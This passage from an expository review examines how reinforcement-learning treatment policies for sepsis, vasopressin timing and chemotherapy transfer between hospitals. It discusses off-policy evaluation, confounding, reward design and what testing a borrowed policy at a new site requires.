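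All the learned policies did worse than the target's clinicians, who scored 0.15, so none was safe by the standard of doing no worse than current care. Even a policy trained with diabetes status visible reached only −0.09. Yet every estimate of their value from the records was far above 0.15, and the estimates ranked the pooled policy above CFPT. A hospital that relied on them would have chosen a worse policy and expected it to improve on current care.

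The benefit of CFPT also depended on the number of local records. With 500 courses, transfer did not reliably improve on learning from the target's records alone. With more data it clearly helped, but the advantage shrank as the target's records became sufficient by themselves.

Killian and colleagues tested the method only in this simulator. Both simulated hospitals used the same physiological model and differed only in how many patients had diabetes, which is a simpler difference than real hospitals are likely to have. The researchers also chose how much to borrow by experiment. A real hospital would have to choose this from its own records, using the same kind of estimate that failed in the table. The method has a practical advantage, though, because the source hospital can share its transition probabilities and policy without sharing patient records.

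A hospital with few records could also use its clinicians' choices as evidence about how patients respond to treatment. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues) estimates transition probabilities by assuming that the recorded treatments were nearly optimal. Suppose survival counts three times as much as avoiding an arrhythmia, and a clinician chooses a dose that raises the risk of arrhythmia by 12 percentage points. If the choice was optimal, the dose must raise the chance of survival by at least 4 percentage points.

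Benac, Sharma and colleagues report better decisions in synthetic problems and in managing hypotension in intensive care. Their method reverses IRL by assuming a reward and using clinicians' decisions to infer the effects of treatment. The same records cannot fully determine both the reward and the treatment effects. If clinicians value survival more than the analyst assumes, the method will overestimate how well their preferred treatments work.

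### A shared model for different priorities

Two hospitals may have patients who respond to treatment in the same way but clinicians with different priorities. One might aim to shrink tumours as much as possible, while the other, a palliative unit, might care more about side effects. Both could plan with the same accurate model of the dynamics, each using its own reward. Clinicians can inspect a simple model, and it needs less data, but it cannot be accurate about everything. Its builders must decide which errors matter least, and that depends on the reward.

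Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, compare three ways to fit such a model. The usual way is to predict the next state as accurately as possible. Decision-focused learning instead looks for the model whose best policy earns the highest return in the true environment, even if its predictions are worse. Their own method, robust decision-focused learning, looks for a model that also works under other priorities. It chooses the model parameters θ to

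maximise E[J(θ, *w*)] subject to J(θ, *w*₀) ≥ δ,

where J(θ, *w*) is the true return of the policy planned with model θ and priorities *w*. The expectation is an average over the priorities that other users might have, *w*₀ stands for the original priorities, and δ is the lowest acceptable return under them.

An artificial problem shows why this can matter. An agent moves across a plane in steps of 1.5 units in the first direction or 5 in the second, but the model must use one step length for both. If the original reward depends only on the first direction, decision-focused learning sets the step length close to 1.5. A user who also cares about the second direction then plans for steps of 1.5 there when they are really 5, and the agent goes over a cliff at 13. The robust method lost almost no return under the original reward and came close to the best possible return under the other rewards.

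Sharma and colleagues then used a simulator of chemotherapy for slow-growing brain tumours. The model was linear, and the reward balanced tumour shrinkage against high drug concentration in the body. When treatment was limited to between four and six doses, the robust model reduced tumour diameter by about 35% and the decision-focused model by 20%. Without that limit, both reduced it by about 50%. Several decision-focused models performed equally well under the original priorities but very differently under others, so someone choosing among them by the original return alone could not tell which would do well if the priorities changed.

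The robust model was deliberately inaccurate. Its typical error in predicting the drug's concentration was 1.70, compared with 0.14 for the model fitted to predict. Late in treatment, it predicted a higher concentration than the patient would have, which made the policy withhold doses when side effects mattered. A clinician who inspected the model to learn about the drug would be misled, even though ease of inspection is one reason to use a simple model.

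In an earlier version of the paper, Sharma, Gottesman and colleagues (2023) also tested the method in an HIV simulator. The reward combined the amount of virus in the blood, the strength of the immune response and penalties for two types of drug. The robust method earned higher returns than the other two methods across the range of priorities, although here they searched for policies with neural networks instead of solving for them exactly.

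The final version adds real records of 5,939 intensive-care stays with low blood pressure from MIMIC-IV. The model described each patient by oxygen level, blood pressure, consciousness and creatinine, and the treatments were fluids, vasopressors, both or neither. One set of priorities favoured blood pressure and kidney function, and the other favoured oxygen and consciousness. Sharma and colleagues report higher returns for the robust method across a range of priorities. Nobody treated patients according to these policies, so the returns are estimates. Sharma and colleagues split the records at random into training, validation and test sets, but all the records came from one hospital, so the test did not measure how the policies would perform at another.

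The theoretical argument for the robust method is weaker than it looks. For a decision-focused model used with new priorities, the paper bounds the error in the estimated value by γ*r*_max/(1 − γ)², where *r*_max is the largest reward. This equals the earlier bound for an unchanged policy when *d* = 2, the largest possible difference between two sets of transition probabilities. With γ = 0.9 and *r*_max = 1, the bound is 90, although no return can exceed 10, so a smaller bound for the robust model does not show that it is better. The paper's simulated example is more informative, because for some priorities the robust model's bound was below the decision-focused model's actual error.

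The method also depends on the dynamics staying the same between hospitals. Training produces a model whose errors do little damage in one environment, but those errors may do more damage where patients respond differently. A hospital that differs in both dynamics and priorities would need to refit the model using local records or a simulator, which borrowing a model was meant to make unnecessary.

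## What tests across hospitals have found

Killian and colleagues tested their borrowed policies directly in a simulator, and every one did worse than the clinicians. With real patients, researchers usually have only a second hospital's records, which reflect that hospital's own treatment practice. They have to estimate from these records what would have happened under a different policy, so the reliability of most tests across hospitals depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

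### Scoring a policy on another hospital's records

The usual method is weighted importance sampling. If patient *i* had a recorded return *G*ᵢ, the weight and the estimate are

*w*ᵢ = Πₜ π(*a*ᵢₜ | *s*ᵢₜ)/*b*(*a*ᵢₜ | *s*ᵢₜ),

Ĵ(π) = Σ *w*ᵢ*G*ᵢ/Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *b* is now the behaviour policy of the second hospital. The basic form of importance sampling divides by the number of patients. Dividing by the total weight keeps the estimate between the lowest and highest recorded returns, but it also adds a bias. With only one patient, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's return under the clinicians' care, whatever policy is being tested.

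The effective sample size shows how many equally weighted patients would carry the same information:

ESS = (Σ *w*ᵢ)²/Σ *w*ᵢ².

If 100 patients have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 100, the ESS is 200²/10,100, or about 4.

Suppose a policy always prescribes one particular dose in each state, and clinicians choose that dose with the same probability at every decision. Only patients whose whole treatment matches the policy have a weight above zero. The table shows how many patients out of 1,000 would match on average.

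| Agreement at each decision | 5 decisions | 10 decisions | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 774 | 599 | 358 |
| 80% | 328 | 107 | 12 |
| 50% | 31 | 1 | 0 |

With 12 patients and mortality of about 40%, the 95% margin of error is roughly 28 percentage points. With one patient, estimated survival is either 0% or 100%.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy in which a language model proposes eight fluid and vasopressor doses and a separate model picks one. On 500 held-out Boston patients, with about ten decisions each, the effective sample size (ESS) was 1.9, so the evaluation rested on the equivalent of about two patients. One patient carried two thirds of the total weight. Even a policy trained only to imitate clinicians had an ESS of 2.5, because small differences between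 the policy's treatment probabilities and the clinicians' multiply over a patient's stay.

A doubly robust estimate, which adds a fitted model of the returns, put the value of Pei and colleagues' policy 0.21 above that of clinicians, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.30. Returns range from −1 to 1, but the same estimator gave random dosing a value of −1.50, which is below the lowest possible return. The interval also understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for error in the fitted models.

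Analysts also have to estimate the behaviour policy, which is another source of error. If clinicians choose a dose half the time and the model puts the probability at 0.4, each ratio is 1.25 times too large, and after ten such decisions the weight is more than nine times too large. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that neural networks gave badly calibrated probabilities in sepsis data. A simple method that looks up the most similar recorded cases was better calibrated and led to better evaluations.

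Fitted Q-evaluation does not use the weights. It learns a function *Q* such that *Q*(*s*, *a*) is close to *r* + γ*Q*(*s′*, π(*s′*)) across the recorded steps, then averages the policy's *Q* values over patients' starting states. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* used it to test a steroid policy on eICU, a database that pools records from many American hospitals. The method gives steadier results than weighting, but *Q* is a guess where clinicians rarely gave the recommended treatment.

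### Why a second hospital does not remove confounding

A simpler test compares patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the policy recommended and patients whose doctors did not. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that Raghu and colleagues plotted estimated mortality against the difference between the recommended and given doses. Estimated mortality was lowest where the doses matched.

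A drug with no effect can produce the same pattern. Suppose 80 of 100 patients are mildly ill, with a 10% risk of death, and 20 are severely ill, with a 50% risk. Doctors give the drug to 10% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones. A policy of never giving the drug agrees with the doctors for 76 patients, of whom 12% die, and disagrees for 24, of whom 37% die.

At a second hospital, 40 of 100 patients are severely ill and doctors have the same habits. Mortality is 15% when treatment agrees with the policy and 44% when it doesn't. The useless policy appears to pass an external test because doctors at both hospitals give more drugs to sicker patients. Adjusting for severity solves the problem only if severity is recorded. Importance sampling has the same limitation because its weights depend only on recorded states.

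Testing a policy at a second hospital can reveal that it fits peculiarities of one database, and it removes the luck of picking the best of many candidates on the same records. It would also help with confounding if the second hospital's doctors chose treatments for different reasons, for example under a protocol that fixed the timing of a drug. Most external tests instead use whatever database is available.

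### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician, trained on Boston records, in 128 other American intensive care units. They estimated that its policy had a higher value than the clinicians' own. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

They had chosen the policy from 500 candidates using the Boston records, so testing it separately was an improvement on reporting the winning score. But both results are open to the objections above. The policy recommended vasopressors almost twice as often as clinicians gave them, so many patients could contribute little to the weighted estimate. The comparison by dose gap also favours policies that agree with clinicians about less severely ill patients. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies undertreated the sickest patients, which adds to the doubt. The external test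 also used death in hospital instead of 90-day survival, so the goal was not quite the same.

The policy also needs measurements that intensive care units collect routinely, while clinicians make many important sepsis decisions earlier, in the emergency department. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (2025), Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, including Komorowski, examined whether emergency department data are adequate for the AI Clinician. A site shift can therefore occur within a single hospital, when a patient is treated on a different ward.

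### Boston to Amsterdam and Beijing

Roggeveen, El Hassouni and colleagues (2020), in *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model for optimizing haemodynamic treatment*, trained a deep Q-network for sepsis on the Boston database and then applied it to records from Amsterdam, the same records Tan and colleagues later used for their discharge-summary reward. Although the patients and the physicians' practice differed markedly between the two databases, the learned policy scored higher than the physicians in off-policy evaluation on both. It used more vasopressors and less fluid than the physicians did.

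Roggeveen and colleagues note that this preference agrees with earlier work. If the earlier policies also came from the Boston database, as the AI Clinician did, they would share any confounding in it, and the agreement would be weaker support than it seems. Roggeveen and colleagues also describe the model's behaviour as safe and reliable, meaning that it started treatment adequately and adjusted it to the severity of illness. This check of clinical plausibility does not guarantee a minimum return, an improvement on clinicians, or a limit on any specific harm.

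Pei and colleagues kept their language model unchanged and refitted the rest of their system on 571 patients at Peking University Third Hospital, where 34% of patients died, compared with 15% in their Boston data. The refitted policy chose only the vasopressor dose.

To make the evaluation possible, they blended each policy with local practice:

π_site = *b* + λ(π − *b*),

where λ lies between 0 and 1, with further reductions in states where the probabilities were still too far apart. They chose the largest λ at which the ESS stayed above a tenth of the validation patients (and above ten) and no patient carried more than a tenth of the weight. The blended policy scored 0.058 above clinicians, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Random dosing, blended in the same way, scored exactly as well as clinicians did. The blending makes the estimate more reliable by testing a policy closer to current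 practice, so the result says little about using the original policy in full.

### Vasopressin in septic shock

Another test covered more than 200 hospitals but only one decision, when to start vasopressin in septic shock. Guidelines suggest considering this second drug if blood pressure stays low on norepinephrine, but randomised trials give little guidance on timing. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a rule on 3,608 patients already receiving norepinephrine at five California hospitals. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule recommends either starting vasopressin or waiting.

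The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical review named after the study's acronym, lists the points in the reward:

- −20 for death, applied to the last recorded hour
- +1 for each hour survived
- +3 if the SOFA score falls over the next six hours
- +1 if lactate falls over the next six hours
- +1 if low blood pressure recovers to at least 65 over the next four hours
- +1 if the norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours

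Kalimouttou and colleagues tested the rule on 628 other patients from the California hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere. The table covers the second group. Its norepinephrine doses are medians, in micrograms per kilogram per minute, when clinicians started vasopressin or would have started it under the rule.

| Records | Hospitals | Patients | Died in hospital | Received vasopressin | Rule would start it | Norepinephrine dose: clinicians | Norepinephrine dose: rule |
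|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (Boston) | 1 | 3,056 | 38% | 48% | 87% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| eICU | 208 | 910 | 28% | 20% | 89% | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| University of Pittsburgh Medical Center | 18 | 6,251 | 43% | 24% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Overall, 87% of patients would have received vasopressin under the rule, compared with the 31% who did, and they would have started it after a median of 4 hours of shock instead of 5. The rule's recommendations hardly varied between databases, although clinicians' practice varied widely.

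The rule's estimated return was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% interval 15 to 52), but this difference cannot be converted into a number of lives saved. The differences for the five parts of the reward were 29 for mortality, 32 for blood pressure, 28 for SOFA, 35 for norepinephrine and 25 for lactate. They add up to 149, so they cannot be on the same scale as the total. Among the 628 California patients, the estimated difference was 15 (interval −48 to 129).

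Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared hours in which clinicians' decisions matched the rule with hours in which they didn't, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Matching the rule was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). If matching caused this reduction in the risk of death in every hour, a patient whose risk of death was 40% when care never matched the rule would have a risk of about 34% when it always did.

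### How much weight the vasopressin result can bear

The study tested the rule less widely than the number of hospitals suggests. The 208 hospitals in eICU contributed about four patients each, too few to show whether the rule works at any one of them, and 61% of the external patients came from the Pittsburgh system. The databases may also record care differently. At the start of shock, 57% of the Pittsburgh patients were on a ventilator, compared with 1% of the Boston patients. Differences in illness are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

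Few patients received the treatment that the rule recommends. Of 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians gave it, 338 started it in the recommended hour. If these counts refer to the external records, another 509 patients neither received the drug nor met the rule's conditions for it, and treatment followed the rule from beginning to end for only about 8% of patients. The Bottom Line adds that the study truncated very large weights in the mortality analysis without reporting how many, and did not report how accurately its model predicted clinicians' decisions. The training algorithm also did not penalize actions that clinicians had never taken in a given situation.

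The reward is also questionable. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours earns the same survival points as one who dies after 44 hours, because each hour alive earns one point and death subtracts 20. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the patient who dies scores slightly higher (22.8 compared with 21.4). The Bottom Line also objects that looking several hours ahead counts some benefits repeatedly. If the SOFA score drops by one point and stays there, the drop can earn 3 points in each of six successive hours, for a total of 18, almost as much as the penalty for death.

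Kalimouttou and colleagues' findings were no longer statistically significant when they gave every part of the reward the same weight, or when they used two-hour time steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio changed to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11).

Kalimouttou and colleagues tried to answer the objection about confounding in several ways. One was to calculate an E-value, which shows how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result. They report 1.46. The calculation converts the odds ratio to an approximate risk ratio of 1/√0.81 ≈ 1.11 and then takes

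1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46.

A factor linked by this ratio to both matching the rule and surviving could therefore account for the whole association. A ratio of about 1.27 would be enough for the interval to include no effect. Prompt control of the infection's source, such as draining an abscess, could plausibly be linked that strongly to both, and the records did not include it. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer attention from staff.

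They also looked for associations that should not exist. Matching the rule did not significantly predict whether a death fell in an odd or even hour. This check can reveal some faults in the analysis but not confounding by severity, since sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd hours. Another check tested a rule that starts vasopressin for everyone two hours after shock begins, which was not associated with lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). The learned rule treats 87% of patients, usually within hours, so the two-hour rule is also the closest simple alternative to it. Either the exact timing of vasopressin matters a great deal or the main result is fragile.

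Adding hospital characteristics to the Pittsburgh analysis gave an odds ratio of 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. Matching the rule was also associated with less than half the odds of needing dialysis or a similar treatment. That difference is surprisingly large, given that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths and little improvement in kidney problems, according to The Bottom Line.

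Those trials tested vasopressin, not this rule. In one of them, patients with less severe shock may have benefited more, which would fit the rule's early starts, but the evidence that the benefit differed by severity was weak (*P* = 0.10). The study gives reasonable grounds for a trial of earlier vasopressin, but not for giving the drug to 87% of patients at a new hospital.

### Prospective evidence, and the missing test of robust policies

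Zhao reviewed the literature through 2025 and found that most work on acute care compares estimated returns in one or two intensive-care databases. Randomised trials are more common for phone messages and other digital support, where trying an unhelpful option is less risky. REINFORCE, for example, tested personalised messages about taking medication. Such trials often measure an immediate response, such as whether someone took a pill or went for a walk, instead of lasting health. They show that a learning system can run in practice, but they cannot show that a vasopressor policy saves lives.

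None of the cross-hospital tests described here compared a policy designed to be robust to reward uncertainty with an ordinary policy at a new site. Each assumed a single reward. The 21-hospital study of early transfer to intensive care did compare robust and ordinary policies, but it varied the dynamics instead of the reward and pooled the hospitals' data.

The missing comparison would be fairly simple to set up. Researchers would fix both policies at the first hospital, then estimate their returns at the second under every reward in the reward set. They could use the same importance weights for every reward, because the weights depend only on the policies. The estimates would show how much the robust policy gained in its worst case and how much it lost under the ordinary reward.

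However, the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If a policy's true return is 0.70 under each of two rewards, and each estimate is independently 0.05 too high or too low with equal probability, the lower estimate averages 0.675. A fair comparison of policies would have to correct for this, especially if one policy's estimates were noisier.

### Testing a policy at a new hospital

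A hospital considering someone else's policy can begin with the easiest test, checking whether its own records are sufficient to evaluate it. The hospital can count how often local clinicians gave the recommended treatment in each kind of situation and compute the ESS. Pei and colleagues required at least five recorded uses of each dose level before going further. Checking the records can also reveal missing measurements and different definitions, such as a ventilation record that omits most ventilated patients. A low ESS means that the records are insufficient to evaluate the policy, not that the policy is bad. Zhao treats a proposed treatment's distance from current practice as a sign of how much of it remains untested.

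If coverage is adequate, the hospital can estimate its own transition probabilities and use them to compute the policy's return. For a robust policy, it should check whether these probabilities lie inside the transition uncertainty set used at the first hospital. Solving the problem again may show that a different policy is better locally, as happened with strategies A and B. Local estimates are also subject to chance and confounding. Repeating the analysis on the most recent year alone also helps, because practice may have changed.

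A hospital can next test whether the recommendation depends on disputed values by evaluating it under each reward in its own set. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* does this kind of test on ventilator policies from Dutch intensive care records, using different weightings of short-term breathing measurements and final outcomes. The same test would have shown a hospital that the apparent benefit of the vasopressin rule depended on how the points were weighted. The hospital could then have asked its clinicians and patients about those weights before going further.

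In silent running, the system makes recommendations from live data but staff do not see them. This reveals practical faults that are not visible in finished records, such as laboratory results that arrive after the decision or a drug that nobody has entered yet. It also shows how often the policy would recommend a forbidden dose or an abrupt change, which is relevant to safety in the sense of avoiding a specified harm. Clinicians can review the cases where they disagree most with the policy. But patients still receive usual care, so silent running cannot show whether following the recommendations would improve outcomes.

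Testing whether a policy lowers mortality takes a controlled trial, ideally a randomised one. To detect a fall in mortality from 40% to 34% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a trial needs about 1,000 patients in each group. The Pittsburgh hospitals supplied about 350 eligible patients each over at least two years, so one such hospital would need more than a decade to enrol enough patients alone. A trial therefore has to involve several hospitals and should report how results differ between them.

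The trial would test the effect of showing recommendations to clinicians, who may change, delay or ignore them. If that halved the benefit, the trial would need about 4,100 patients in each group. Zhao recommends specifying in advance when clinicians can override the policy and how the analysis will handle those cases. Randomising whole units instead of individual patients would stop doctors from applying what they learn from one group to the other, but it usually requires more patients.

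After adoption, the hospital needs to monitor recommendations, overrides, outcomes in different groups of patients, and data quality. A sudden rise in vasopressor recommendations might come from sicker patients, a new laboratory test or a software fault. Staff should know in advance when to switch the system off. Monitoring gets harder as more doctors follow the policy, because if they all do, new records no longer show what happens to similar patients under other treatments. The hospital can preserve a comparison for a while by introducing the system later in some units than in others, and can restore one by repeating a small randomised test after a major change in care.
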